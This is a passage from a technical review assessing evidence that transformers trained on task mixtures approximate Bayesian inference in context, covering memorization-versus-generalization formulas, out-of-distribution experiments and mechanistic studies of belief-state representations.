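The formula would have little testable content if researchers could choose the complexities freely. Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimated it by compressing the Python code for each predictor along with any data it needs, such as the full list of urns for M. They used the smallest result from four compression programs. A strength of this estimate is that it doesn't depend on the network's behaviour, whereas Carroll and colleagues estimated complexity from the trained networks.

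However, the estimate measures the length of a Python program, and some short programs may be hard for a transformer to implement. The fitted exponent β has to convert program length into complexity for the transformer. Wurgaft and colleagues call the simple relation they assume between the two a "crucial limitation".

The conversion failed in three classification configurations. The programs for M and G had almost the same compressed size when there were few tasks, and the two predictors performed similarly, so the formula did not strongly favour M, but the transformers memorized anyway. Wurgaft and colleagues then multiplied the size of G's program by 5 in those three configurations only. The fit improved, although the formula still gave M too little weight in some cases. This is accommodation, since the theory does not predict the factor of 5, but they report it openly and it affects only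 a small part of the results.

### Predictions that could have failed

Wurgaft and colleagues use fitted curves to test two of the three further predictions they draw from the formula. The first is that a network's position should follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against N^(1−α). They fitted such a curve to each training run separately, with three additional free parameters. One of these was the curve's ceiling, which the theory fixes at 1 because the weight on M should eventually reach 1. The curves fitted well, but their ceilings differed from 1. The second prediction is that behaviour should change fastest near the point where the two strategies are equally probable. They calculated the rate of change from the same fitted curves, which are steepest near their midpoints, so this result adds little evidence for the formula.

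The most interesting prediction concerns the time to memorization, which they define as the training step at which a network is halfway between G and M. Setting the log odds to zero gives

N* = (complexity term / (γ × ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

They predicted that N* would grow faster than linearly with the number of tasks, but the general formula doesn't guarantee this. If M's complexity is proportional to the number of tasks, G's is negligible and ΔL is constant, N* grows as the number of tasks raised to the power β/(1−α). With α = 0.5, growth is linear if β is 0.5 and slower if β is smaller, unless ΔL also falls. The prediction therefore depends on the fitted parameters and on how quickly ΔL shrinks, and linear or slower growth in the networks would have counted against it.

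In the urn task, the observed times grew faster than linearly, as predicted. With 256 and 512 tasks, Wurgaft and colleagues had to train for 2 million and 10 million steps instead of the usual 100,000, and to lower the learning rate gradually. The last two observed times departed from the predicted curve because the networks moved toward memorization more slowly than expected. So the experiment supports the direction of the prediction better than its exact values.

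Raventós and colleagues had earlier found that a related time grew only as the number of tasks to the power 0.47. Their result need not conflict with this one, because they measured when a network came closest to the generalizing predictor, and a network can begin to move away from that predictor long before it is halfway to the other. They also used regression instead of urns.

Wurgaft and colleagues also disagree with Raventós and colleagues about training above the task diversity threshold. Raventós and colleagues found that networks there keep getting closer to the generalizing predictor as training continues. Wurgaft and colleagues reproduced this, but also found that the networks approach the memorizing predictor faster, and they conclude that such networks are slowly heading toward memorization. If a network's forecasts were always a blend of M and G, it could not approach both, since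 moving toward one would mean moving away from the other. The networks must therefore have some other error that shrinks with training, which the formula leaves out.

The clearest failure is that networks trained with a constant learning rate often levelled off before reaching M, although the formula implies that a network will eventually memorize whenever M has the lower training loss. Wurgaft and colleagues suspected that training gets stuck, and found that gradually lowering the learning rate could bring networks closer to the predicted path. However, some networks levelled off again when trained for longer, and in regression the remedy worked with 500 warm-up steps, during which the learning rate rises to its full value, but largely failed with 5,000. The researchers acknowledge that their assumptions don't account for this deviation. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context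 Recall* (2025) describes a similar result in earlier research, where a Bayesian posterior roughly matched a neural network's and training settings could explain the remaining differences. Such differences support the word "approximately" only if someone can predict them from the settings.

### Competition between strategies without Bayes

Other researchers describe the same transitions as competition between parts of a network. According to Wurgaft and colleagues, Singh and colleagues found that transformers first learn to copy labels using induction heads, attention circuits that find an earlier occurrence of an item and copy what followed it, and that these circuits become less important as the network memorizes. Nguyen and Reddy (2024) observed the same kind of competition in a simplified classification task and modelled how it unfolds under gradient descent. Park and colleagues (2024)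 trained transformers on a finite mixture of Markov chains, in which the next symbol depends on the current one. They described the networks as blends of four strategies, which either memorize or generalize and use either single symbols or pairs of symbols.

Accounts tied to induction heads can't cover every case, because Wurgaft and colleagues saw transient generalization in the urn task with a one-layer transformer that never learned induction heads. But they don't explain how gradient descent produces the trade-off between loss and complexity, so both accounts could be right, and the formula could summarize the outcome of competition between circuits.

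The S-shaped curve can't show what the Bayesian description adds. If the log odds of M grow at a constant rate r over some measure of time, the weight w on M changes at the rate r × w × (1 − w). Biologists use the same equation to describe how a type of organism with a constant growth advantage replaces another. Any account in which one strategy has a constant growth advantage over another therefore gives the same curve.

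The Bayesian account has testable content because it requires the growth rate to be proportional to ΔL, which researchers can calculate from the two predictors, and the starting handicap to follow from the sizes of the two programs. The same α, β and γ must also work for every number of tasks within a configuration. Park and colleagues' method fits a separate set of weights for each number of tasks and each point in training, so it describes the transitions but can't predict unmeasured conditions. The best test would compare the Bayesian formula with a non-Bayesian one that also has three parameters. Wurgaft and colleagues' ablations, which remove one parameter at a time, show that their formula needs all three, but not that its Bayesian form is better than the alternatives.

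### The criticism from 2026

The main direct criticism so far comes from Aswadi and colleagues, who object to comparing forecasts alone. Their objection also applies to Wurgaft and colleagues' measurements. In the urn task, for example, the forecast for the next ball depends only on the average proportions under the posterior, not on how spread out the posterior is.

This objection is weaker when researchers compare forecasts over many prompts. Two posteriors that agree on the next ball will usually disagree after a few more draws, because forecasts from the more uncertain one change faster. Aswadi and colleagues also rely only on forecasts, and the posteriors they recovered showed the same two transitions. That supports the description in terms of M and G, but they did not test the formula for the weights.

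### Predicting the size of the gap

The requirement that deviations follow from stated limits is the hardest to meet. In experiments, the gap shrinks with more layers even when the amount of training stays fixed. In one of Feder and Urbanke's sources, each symbol combines two independent components through a known code. The largest gap there fell from 0.124 bits with two layers to 0.044 and 0.049 in two runs with four. In another source, where the rows of the transition table have no shared preference, it fell from 0.087 bits to 0.037 and 0.041. These comparisons separate the effect of layers from that of training, which was not possible in the hidden-code experiment.

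Feder and Urbanke connect such gaps to an older theory of predictors with a limited number of memory states, which gives bounds on the loss a predictor with a given amount of memory must incur. The capped counter for the two coins is one such predictor. But a transformer's layers and weights don't translate directly into a number of states, and Feder and Urbanke use the theory to explain why a gap should exist rather than to calculate it.

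The bound from Wakayama and Suzuki assumes a network of the best size for the data, so it can't predict how much worse a network of the wrong size performs. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) studies depth, width, prompt length and training time together for linear regression. It finds that the architecture needed depends strongly on the statistics of the training tasks. A general rule based only on the number of parameters is therefore unlikely to work, even for regression.

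Wurgaft and colleagues fitted β at each width of the network's feed-forward layers and found that it falls exponentially as the width grows, which means that wider networks penalise complexity less and memorize more. Before training a network of a new width, someone could use this pattern to predict its β, calculate the resulting blend of M and G, and state in bits how far the network's forecasts should be from M's.

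## Experiments with prompts from outside the training distribution

Testing the extrapolation claim requires prompts that almost never appear in the training data. The training loss barely constrains a network on such prompts, so if it still follows Bayes' rule, the cause must be its architecture or the course of its training. Researchers have run such tests since 2021, with mixed results. Some networks match the Bayesian forecast to within a hundredth of a bit, some predict better than it does, and some give sensible answers where no Bayesian forecast exists.

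### Equal loss and unequal learning

Xie and colleagues built a synthetic dataset, GINC, to satisfy the assumptions of their theorem. They generated 1,000 training documents, totaling about 10 million tokens, from an equal mixture of five hidden Markov models. They trained transformers and LSTMs on versions with vocabularies of 50, 100 and 150 tokens, then tested each network on prompts with up to 64 examples of 3 to 10 tokens each. They counted an answer as correct if it was the most probable output under the prompt concept.

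Two controls support the idea that training on a mixture of concepts makes a network learn in context. When every training document came from the same concept, extra examples in the prompt did not raise accuracy. In-context learning also failed after training on random transitions, even though that data contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens.

The next comparison is harder for the theory to explain. The table gives each network's validation loss and its accuracy on prompts with 64 examples of 10 tokens, with 95% intervals.

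| Vocabulary | 12-layer transformer | 16-layer transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | loss 1.33, accuracy 81.2 ± 7.1% | loss 1.33, accuracy 84.7 ± 3.4% | loss 1.35, accuracy 95.8 ± 1.1% |
| 100 | loss 1.42, accuracy 84.6 ± 3.0% | loss 1.43, accuracy 88.7 ± 1.6% | loss 1.44, accuracy 95.8 ± 1.5% |
| 150 | loss 1.28, accuracy 98.4 ± 0.4% | loss 1.28, accuracy 98.1 ± 0.5% | loss 1.31, accuracy 99.2 ± 1.1% |

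Xie and colleagues conclude that larger models can learn better in context even when their pretraining loss is the same. Their theorem does not cover this, because it assumes an exact fit. The evidence for an effect of size is weaker than their conclusion suggests. The accuracy intervals for 12 and 16 layers overlap at every vocabulary size, and the 16-layer model did no better with a vocabulary of 150 tokens. With 50 tokens, a 4-layer transformer was much less accurate, at 60.2%, but it also had a higher loss, at 1.50. The effect of architecture is much clearer. With the two smaller vocabularies, the LSTM was far more accurate than the 12- and 16-layer transformers, despite a slightly higher loss and fewer parameters. Xie and colleagues suggest that LSTMs may benefit from their similarity to hidden Markov models.

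The order of the examples also mattered. "An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" tested a 4-layer transformer on ten sets of four examples, using all 24 orders of each set. Accuracy varied by 10 to 40% between orders of the same set. This variation could be consistent with Bayesian inference because the training source isn't exchangeable. Under a hidden Markov model, the probability of each join between examples depends on the examples on either side of it, so the exact predictor's answers could also vary with order when there are only four examples. Testing this would require comparing the transformer's answers with the exact predictor's on the same prompts, since accuracy against the right answer doesn't measure how closely the two agree.

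Xie and colleagues found that their networks failed on concepts missing from the training mixture. They suggested that a network that has learned general operations like copying or reordering might still handle a concept that is a new combination of familiar parts, such as a meaning and a format.

### Less collapse than Bayes' rule

*A Research Question* asked what a transformer trained on the 2/3 and 1/3 coins would do with tosses of a fair coin, but reported no experiment. On such tosses, Bayes' rule eventually favours one of the two training coins almost completely. Ujváry and colleagues studied the general question in small-scale experiments and found that transformers were less prone than Bayes' rule to collapse onto a single component of the training mixture. They compare this behaviour with a tempered posterior and note that it may help when the model is misspecified.

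This result counts against the extrapolation claim, because Bayes' rule makes a definite forecast on such prompts and the networks departed from it. It doesn't show that the networks hedge because they have detected something wrong with the prior, since a network with limited memory would also look cautious. The counter discussed earlier, which stores the lead of heads over tails only between −5 and 5, has an excess loss of about 0.006 bits per toss on the two training coins. In the long run, the 2/3 coin produces a stored lead of 1 four times as often as the 1/3 coin does, a lead of 2 sixteen times as often, and a lead of 5 about 1,000 times as often. On a fair coin, the forecasts that follow from these odds have an excess loss that rises from zero at a stored lead of 0 to 0.085 bits at 5 or −5. The stored lead spends equal time at each of its 11 values, so the counter's average excess loss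 is 0.062 bits per toss, while the exact posterior's approaches 0.085 bits. The counter does better on the fair coin because it can't accumulate enough evidence to become certain.

Tempering can also appear when prompts are longer than those in training. *Universal priors* (2026) studies transformers trained for empirical Bayes problems, which involve estimating many quantities whose shared prior is unknown. To test how closely the transformers match the Bayesian estimator, the researchers used short lists of candidate priors, for which they could compute that estimator exactly. They chose lists on which the estimator has a sizeable error, so that a small difference between it and the network would be meaningful. The network came very close to the exact estimator. But on prompts longer than those in training, its behaviour matched a posterior with the likelihood raised to a power, which is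 the same as a tempered posterior.

This could happen because attention computes weighted averages, so a network may track the share of heads better than the number of tosses. Suppose it trained on prompts of 100 tosses and treats 1,000 tosses with 550 heads as if they were 100 tosses with 55. It then computes odds of 2¹⁰ from a lead of 10 heads, instead of 2¹⁰⁰ from the true lead of 100. This is exactly a tempered posterior with η = 0.1. If real networks work this way, the discount depends on how much longer the prompt is than the training sequences, not on whether the prior is wrong. Testing fair and biased coins at the same prompt lengths would separate the two explanations.

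### Combining rules that never occurred together

Ujváry and colleagues also found that transformers can generalize compositionally, combining familiar parts in new ways, even when the Bayesian posterior is undefined. The tasks were rules of formal languages, and the networks solved harder tasks than those they had trained on, according to the talk abstract *LLMs, Implicit Bayesian inference and compositional Generalization* (Ujváry, 2025).

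Prompts from outside the training distribution can be a problem for the Bayesian account. Suppose every training sequence follows one of two rules. One reverses a list of letters, so "abc" becomes "cba", and the other doubles each letter, so "abc" becomes "aabbcc". A prompt then shows examples that do both, turning "abc" into "ccbbaa". Such examples have zero probability under either rule, so the posterior over the two rules is undefined.

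Tempering doesn't help, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. With η = 0, the posterior equals the prior, and the forecast is an average of the two rules' predictions. Neither rule ever produces "ccbbaa", so any such average gives it a probability of zero. Describing the training source differently doesn't help either, since every description assigns the same probabilities to the same sequences. Ujváry and colleagues conclude that no form of generalized Bayesian inference that uses only the training data can explain this behaviour.

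The words "using only the training data" allow defenders to reply that the network has a wider prior that includes the combined rule. Even a prior probability of one in a billion would be enough, because a single example of "abc" becoming "ccbbaa" rules out the other two tasks. But this reply explains any successful combination equally well, so it predicts little unless someone specifies the wider prior before seeing which combinations the network can handle. In the earlier regression experiments, the family from which the researchers drew the training tasks provided such a prior, but there is no obvious family for a set of formal-language rules.

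*Transcending Bayesian Inference*, a closely related abstract, proposes that transformers succeed here because they learn general algorithms instead of only fitting the training mixture. A network that has learned reversing and doubling as separate operations, as in the invented example, could apply them in turn. This is a hypothesis about the network's internal computation, and outputs alone can't confirm it. The composition result also differs in kind from the result on collapse. The Bayesian account makes no prediction where the posterior is undefined, so the experiments reveal a gap in the account rather than an error.

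Some researchers have tried to fill this gap by taking the starting odds between tasks from the network itself. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) considers prompts that combine worked examples with an instruction that never occurred in training. Its reference predictor agrees with the exact Bayesian predictor on familiar prompts. For an unfamiliar instruction, it starts with the odds that the network assigns to the tasks and updates them on the examples by Bayes' rule. Suppose the network's response to a new instruction favours task A over task B by 4 to 1, and each example is twice as probable under B. After three examples the odds are 4 to 8, so B is twice as probable as A. Bayes' rule doesn't predict the starting odds, but it does predict how quickly the examples should change them, and that prediction can be tested against the network's behaviour.

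*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) also uses Bayes' rule to define its "extrapolative" mode of task learning, but replaces the prior over the training tasks with a prior over the whole family. For a die of unknown bias, that family is every possible set of probabilities for the faces. This kind of extrapolation covers new members of a known family but not rules outside it. Panwar and colleagues' experiment with families of squares and products went further, testing function families absent from training. *Surprising Deviations from Bayesian View in In-Context Learning* reports the same kind of generalization, but its set-up and terms are so close to theirs that it adds little independent evidence.

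### Costs that a Bayesian predictor forecast in advance

The best evidence for the extrapolation claim comes from Feder and Urbanke, who gave trained transformers sequences that violated the assumptions of their training data. For each test, they used only the training family and prior to work out what the exact Bayesian predictor would do, then measured what the network did.

In one test, the networks had trained on sequences of 64 symbols in which each symbol stands for a pair of coordinates with eight possible values each. The two coordinates follow independent Markov chains, and the table linking symbols to pairs is the same in every training sequence. Feder and Urbanke then relabelled the symbols at random in the test sequences. A predictor that still reads the symbols with the old table sees two coordinates that are no longer independent. If it can only multiply separate forecasts for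 the two coordinates, some excess loss remains however long the sequence is:

remaining loss = H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V)

U and V are the current coordinates, U′ and V′ are the next ones, and H is the entropy, the average number of bits needed to encode the outcome. Suppose U′ and V′ are always equal, and their shared value is as unpredictable as a fair coin flip. Encoding them separately takes two bits instead of the one needed to encode them together, so the separate forecasts waste one bit per token.

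Feder and Urbanke ran the test at two settings of a parameter, called depth, that controls how strongly each coordinate favours a few successors.

| Depth | Predicted limit | Exact Bayesian predictor after 1,024 tokens | Transformer after 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.966 bits | 1.039 bits | 1.040 bits |
| 4 | 2.237 bits | 2.299 bits | 2.309 bits |

The exact predictor is still above the limit after 1,024 tokens, as expected while it is still learning the two chains. The transformer had almost exactly the loss of a predictor that keeps using the old table, although it could have done better than Bayes' rule here by detecting that the coordinates were no longer independent and tracking the symbols directly. The match was less close early in the sequence. After 32 tokens at depth 4, the gap to Bayes was 0.209 bits for the two-layer transformer and 0.062 bits for four-layer networks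 with the same amount of training.

In another test, one or both coordinates switched to a new table of transition probabilities after 256 tokens. The exact Bayesian predictor for the training family assumes that sources never change, so it keeps counting the old tokens as evidence. For example, suppose that 256 tosses come from a coin that lands heads with probability 0.2, and the next 768 from one that lands heads with probability 0.8. A Bayesian predictor that assumes a single coin, with every bias equally likely beforehand, would then give heads a probability of about 0.65 on average, because a quarter of its evidence comes from the old coin.

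Since the two coordinates are independent, changing both should add exactly twice as much loss as changing one. At 1,024 tokens, the predicted extra loss was 0.345 bits, or twice 0.173, and the transformer's was 0.350. Feder and Urbanke point out that any predictor treating the coordinates separately and symmetrically would show this doubling. The transformer's total loss is better evidence for Bayes' rule, because it tracked the exact predictor's before the change, through the jump, and during the slow recovery. At all 14 times they tested after the change, the differences in extra loss were consistent with zero.

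Two of the four tests that Feder and Urbanke describe beyond the learning curve use prompts from the training family, so they support the fit claim but not the extrapolation claim. In the test on symbols that appear for the first time, eight-layer networks stayed within 0.015 bits of the exact predictor at every depth and prompt length. In the copying test, the network trained on shuffled sequences stayed within 0.0043 bits of a Bayesian predictor that uses only frequencies over the first sixteen tokens, which confirms that this network was a fair baseline for measuring the value of copying.

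Matching the extra loss that Bayes' rule incurs under a wrong assumption is more impressive than matching its forecasts on familiar data, because training gives a network no incentive to make the same mistakes. But the permutation test mainly shows that the network keeps the old table and treats the coordinates as independent. A predictor that kept a separate count table for each coordinate and forecast the observed frequencies would approach the same limit without any prior or posterior. Feder and Urbanke also say, more generally, that agreement in loss does not show that a network computes a posterior. They note that their evidence comes from synthetic sources with at most 64 symbols and networks with at most 26 million parameters, and that some baselines rest on a single training run.

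They predict from these results that when a language model reads text unlike its training data, its wrong assumptions will keep making its predictions worse however long the prompt is. They also predict that the model will adapt to a change in the source no faster than a posterior that assumes no change. They expect the correspondence to fail when the training data are not fresh draws from a stable family, since the network then has no well-defined Bayesian predictor to imitate.

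### Averages of familiar functions

Müller and colleagues also tested transformers on functions that were absent from training, as in the experiment where training on step functions led to smooth forecasts. Their networks had 4 or 8 layers, and they chose the size and training settings that gave the lowest training loss. In one experiment, the training functions were sine waves that differed only in horizontal offset. The researchers then gave the network points from a wave with two-thirds of the training frequency. The network's forecast was nearly a flat line, as was the exact posterior predictive. Many offsets fit such data about equally badly, and averaging the corresponding waves gives an almost flat line.

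In another experiment, the training functions were either sine waves or sloped straight lines, never both at once. Given points from a slightly sloped wave, the network forecast a sloped wave. Bayes' rule explains this forecast, although it resembles the compositional generalization that Ujváry and colleagues describe. The posterior predictive is a weighted average of waves and lines, and the average of a wave and a line is a sloped wave. With equal weights, the forecast has half the height of the training waves and half the slope of the lines. Averaging cannot produce "ccbbaa", however, when every rule gives it a probability of zero.

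Averaging works only while the posterior remains spread over several functions. As more points arrive, the posterior concentrates on one kind of function, and Müller and colleagues show that the forecast for sine and line data can start out good and then get worse. The failure with step functions is more surprising. When steps can go either up or down, averaging two step functions from the prior can produce a bump, but the posterior still doesn't combine them to fit one.

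This happens because each function has to fit the data by itself. Suppose the true function is 0.5 on the left third of the range, 1 in the middle and 0.5 on the right. It is the average of a function that steps up from 0 to 1 and another that steps down from 1 to 0. Each of these is wrong by 0.5 on both outer thirds, while a function that steps from 0.5 to 0.75 is wrong by only 0.25 on two of the thirds. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, as in these experiments, each set of three points, one from each third, makes the function with the smaller step about 140 million times more probable relative to either of the others. The posterior therefore favours functions with small steps, and its average is much flatter than the bump. More data makes this worse. The network's forecast was also too flat, so it reproduced the exact posterior's failure.

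Müller and colleagues also found that the network can fail where exact Bayesian inference does not. They moved the levels of the bump further apart, which made the data less probable under the prior. The exact posterior stays well defined however small that probability becomes. The network followed the posterior closely while the data were fairly probable, but as they became less probable, it gradually shifted to predicting roughly the value of the nearest example in the prompt. This shift happened long before the probability reached zero.

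For prompts of probability zero, they used an even simpler experiment. They trained 100 small feed-forward networks, each with different random starting weights, to classify two inputs, 0 and 1. All of them learned the two training inputs, but their outputs varied widely between 0 and 1, where there were no training data. After the researchers added a little noise to the training inputs, so that values in between sometimes occurred, the networks behaved much more predictably. These networks didn't learn in context, so the experiment provides little evidence about transformers given examples. But it shows that one network's sensible answer to an impossible input may be an accident of its starting weights, so composition results need repeated training runs.

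### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement may come from the width of the prior. With a prior over only two coins, Bayes' rule and a tempered posterior with η = 0.1 give very different forecasts after 55 heads in 100 tosses, 0.666 and 0.556. With every bias equally likely, the forecasts are 0.549 and 0.542. A network that discounts its evidence is therefore easy to detect in the first case and very hard in the second. Feder and Urbanke's product sources have wide, continuous priors, so their tests could hardly have revealed the hedging that Ujváry and colleagues found. The test with a change of source has the same weakness. Tempering weakens old and new evidence equally, so in the example where the coin changes after 256 tosses, a tempered forecast with η = 0.1 would also be about 0.65. The two results are therefore compatible. Transformers may keep the structural assumptions of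 their training family while being less certain than Bayes' rule about which of a few components applies.

The kind of shift matters too. After the relabelling, each coordinate still produces a table of counts much like those from training, perhaps with weaker preferences. Only the relation between the two tables is abnormal, and that does not affect a network that treats them separately. This probably explains why the network's forecasts remained so close to Bayes' rule on sequences that the training family could hardly produce. With the fair coin, the forecast depends on the lead of heads over tails, and that lead is itself abnormal. The two training coins almost never produce a lead near zero in 1,000 tosses, so the network gets little practice with that input. Müller and colleagues' widening steps are a similar case, since every function in the prior fits the data badly. If this explanation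 is right, a network should follow Bayes' rule on an unfamiliar prompt when the summaries it computes from the prompt fall within their usual range, but nobody has yet tested this directly.

Larger networks came closer to the Bayesian predictor on Feder and Urbanke's relabelled sequences. Müller and colleagues found that longer training had the same effect on the mixture of waves and lines, although with diminishing returns. In GINC, size mattered less than architecture. None of these experiments shows whether a larger network would hedge less on a misspecified prompt. Greater capacity would remove the effect of a limited counter, for example, but not a tendency to track proportions instead of totals. One experiment could vary the width of the prior, the size of the network and the strength of the shift by training transformers of several sizes on mixtures of 2, 10 and 1,000 coins, then testing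 each on a fair coin at several prompt lengths.

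## Studies of the internal computation: whether the account constrains mechanisms

Two networks can make identical forecasts by different computations, so comparing forecasts can't settle the mechanism claim, that a network's internal computation represents a posterior and updates it. To test that claim, researchers study activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer.

The neuroscientist David Marr separated three questions about any information-processing system: what it computes, which representations and algorithm it uses, and which physical parts run the algorithm. All cash registers add, but one may use decimal digits and another binary. The posterior predictive describes what a network computes. The mechanism claim is about the algorithm, like the claim in psychology that minds literally carry out Bayes' rule. So the Bayesian account constrains mechanisms only if knowing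 the posterior predictive rules out some of the algorithms a network might be running.

### Several algorithms for one posterior mean

Linear regression suggests that it hardly narrows them at all. Suppose each task is a list of weights w from a standard normal distribution, and each output is the weighted sum of the inputs, w·x, plus normal noise with variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the posterior probability of w is, up to a constant,

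−1/(2σ²) × sum of (y − w·x)² − ½ × |w|²

This expression is quadratic in w, so the posterior is normal and its mean is also its most probable value. The posterior mean therefore minimises the sum of squared errors plus σ²|w|², which is what ridge regression minimises. Setting the gradient of this sum to zero gives the ridge formula from the earlier regression experiments.

The formula determines the answer but not how to compute it. In the earlier case with one weight, a noise variance of 0.25, and a single example with input 1 and output 1, at least four procedures produce the answer, 0.8.

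| Procedure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Closed formula | 1/1.25 = 0.8 |
| Gradient descent from 0, with a step size of 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.75, … |
| Newton's method for the reciprocal of 1.25, from 0.5 | 0.5, 0.688, 0.784, 0.7997, … |
| Bayesian updating, one example at a time | (1 × 0 + 4 × 1)/5 = 0.8 |

Bayesian updating tracks the posterior's precision, the reciprocal of its variance, which is 5 here. The closed formula computes the precision multiplied by the noise variance, which is 1.25. Gradient descent stores only its current estimate and never computes how uncertain that estimate is. A network that ran gradient descent to convergence would therefore match the posterior mean exactly without representing a posterior.

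Gradient descent is a serious candidate because attention can carry it out. If a linear model's weights start at zero, the first step sets them to a multiple of the sum of y × x over the examples. The forecast for a new input is then proportional to the sum of the example outputs, each multiplied by the dot product of its input with the new input. An attention layer computes this sum if it uses the raw dot products as its attention weights, without the softmax that normally makes them positive and sum to one. Researchers call this linear attention.

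In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald and colleagues (2022) built by hand a self-attention layer that performs a step of gradient descent, then trained small attention-only transformers on regression. The trained networks either had weights that matched the construction or made very similar predictions. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent because they learned to correct for the curvature of the loss. In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek and colleagues (2022) proved that transformers can implement both gradient descent and closed-form ridge regression. The researchers also decoded the task's weights from the late layers of trained networks.

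Later work complicated the gradient-descent account. Fu and colleagues (2023) found that successive layers of trained transformers resembled steps of Newton's method, which converges much faster than gradient descent. Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, describe a one-layer linear attention network whose prediction amounts to one gradient step multiplied by a matrix stored in the weights during training. One such matrix is enough when the inputs have the same statistics in every prompt. When those statistics vary, no single stored matrix suits every prompt, and *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* finds that extra layers help by taking several steps. The ridge formula is the target in both cases, so researchers can't predict the circuit from the formula alone.

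### What every good predictor must keep

Bayes' rule constrains the information a network needs more than the algorithm it runs. A sufficient statistic is a summary of the prompt that keeps everything the prompt reveals about the latent task. For coins of unknown bias, the numbers of heads and tails are sufficient. A network that loses part of this information must make worse predictions on some prompts, whatever its algorithm.

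Feder and Urbanke write the Bayesian predictor as a sufficient statistic followed by a map from the statistic to a forecast. For coin flips, only the map depends on the prior. They suggest that attention selects and accumulates the statistic, while the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, learn the map. They present this as a hypothesis, since they measured only losses.

The best-known supporting case is a Markov chain whose transition probabilities change from one sequence to the next. The sufficient statistic for predicting the next symbol is the number of times each symbol has followed the current one. Suppose the alphabet is A, B and C, and the sequence so far is A B A C A B A. B has followed A twice, C once and A never. If every possible set of transition probabilities from A was equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule adds one to each count, which gives B a probability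 of 3/6, C 2/6 and A 1/6.

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman and colleagues (2024) found attention heads, called statistical induction heads, that estimate the probability of each possible next symbol. These heads average over what followed every earlier occurrence of the current symbol instead of copying what followed one of them. During training, the networks first gave every symbol equal probability, then used the frequencies of single symbols, and finally used the frequencies of the symbols that had followed the current one.

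An average over successors gives B a probability of 2/3, whereas the Bayesian forecast is 1/2. Correcting the average requires knowing that there were only three successors. Feder and Urbanke cite a possible solution from D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), who found that a token marking the start of the sequence can supply the needed smoothing. Suppose the head gives each of the three successors a weight of 1 and the starting token a weight of 3, and the starting token contributes an equal forecast for every symbol. Scaled to add up to one, the weights give B a probability of 2/6 + 3/6 × 1/3 = 1/2. The weight on the starting token would then encode the prior.

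The Bayesian account does rule out some mechanisms. When all rows of the table share an unknown preference for certain symbols, the successors of every symbol become relevant, so a head that attends only to earlier occurrences of the current symbol can't be enough. But the account doesn't determine how a network stores the statistic. In the two-coin example, a network could track either the lead of heads over tails or the odds.

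### The geometry of belief states

In a hidden Markov process, the sufficient statistic is itself a posterior, because the best forecast depends on the belief state, meaning the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) looked for belief states in transformers trained on such processes.

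Their main example, called Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. At each step the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the token most likely in its current state with probability 0.85 and each of the other tokens with probability 0.075. To update the belief, an observer first allows for a possible move and then multiplies each state's probability by its probability of emitting the observed token.

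| Tokens so far | State favouring A | State favouring B | State favouring C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| B, A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

Each row adds up to one, apart from rounding, so every belief state is a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. Updating on a token maps the whole triangle to a smaller region inside it. The points an observer can reach therefore form a fractal of shrunken, distorted copies of itself. This fractal is a much more specific prediction than a single forecast.

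Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3 and recorded its 64 final-layer activations for every possible input. They fitted a linear probe, a linear regression that predicts the three probabilities from the activations. The probe's predictions closely reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training, so it wasn't simply a product of the architecture. A probe fitted on 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the probe's predictions all fell at the centre of the triangle.

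The result is impressive, but much of it follows from the identity claim. As Shai and colleagues explain, a network can keep forecasting optimally only if it distinguishes pasts that imply different futures. Their Zero-One-Random process, which repeats 0, 1 and a random bit, shows why. After "01", an observer who didn't know the starting point would know that the next token is the random one. After "10", the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases the next token has a 1/2 chance of being 1, but the token after it is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 3/4 chance of being 1 in the second. A network that kept only its next-token forecast would therefore do worse one step later.

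Finding the belief states in a network's activations doesn't show that it applies Bayes' rule, since any near-optimal predictor must carry this information somewhere. The same problem applies to the topic information that researchers have decoded from language-model embeddings. It is surprising that the belief states are linear in the activations, since a hand-built transformer solves another of these processes, RRXOR, perfectly without representing them linearly. In the trained RRXOR network, a linear probe failed on each layer alone and succeeded only on all the layers together. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the network uses the representation to carry out Bayesian updates.

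Another weakness of Mess3 as evidence is that its belief states and next-token probabilities are linear functions of each other, so no linear probe can tell them apart (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*). The fractal in the last layer could therefore represent the network's next-token probabilities rather than its belief states.

### Adding corrections instead of updating

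Bayes' rule works through a sequence one token at a time, with each belief computed from the one before. An attention layer processes all positions in parallel and adds up contributions from earlier tokens. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, used this difference to predict what a one-layer transformer would compute on Mess3. They replaced Bayes' rule with a sum:

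constrained belief = average belief + sum over tokens so far of (belief given that token alone − average belief)

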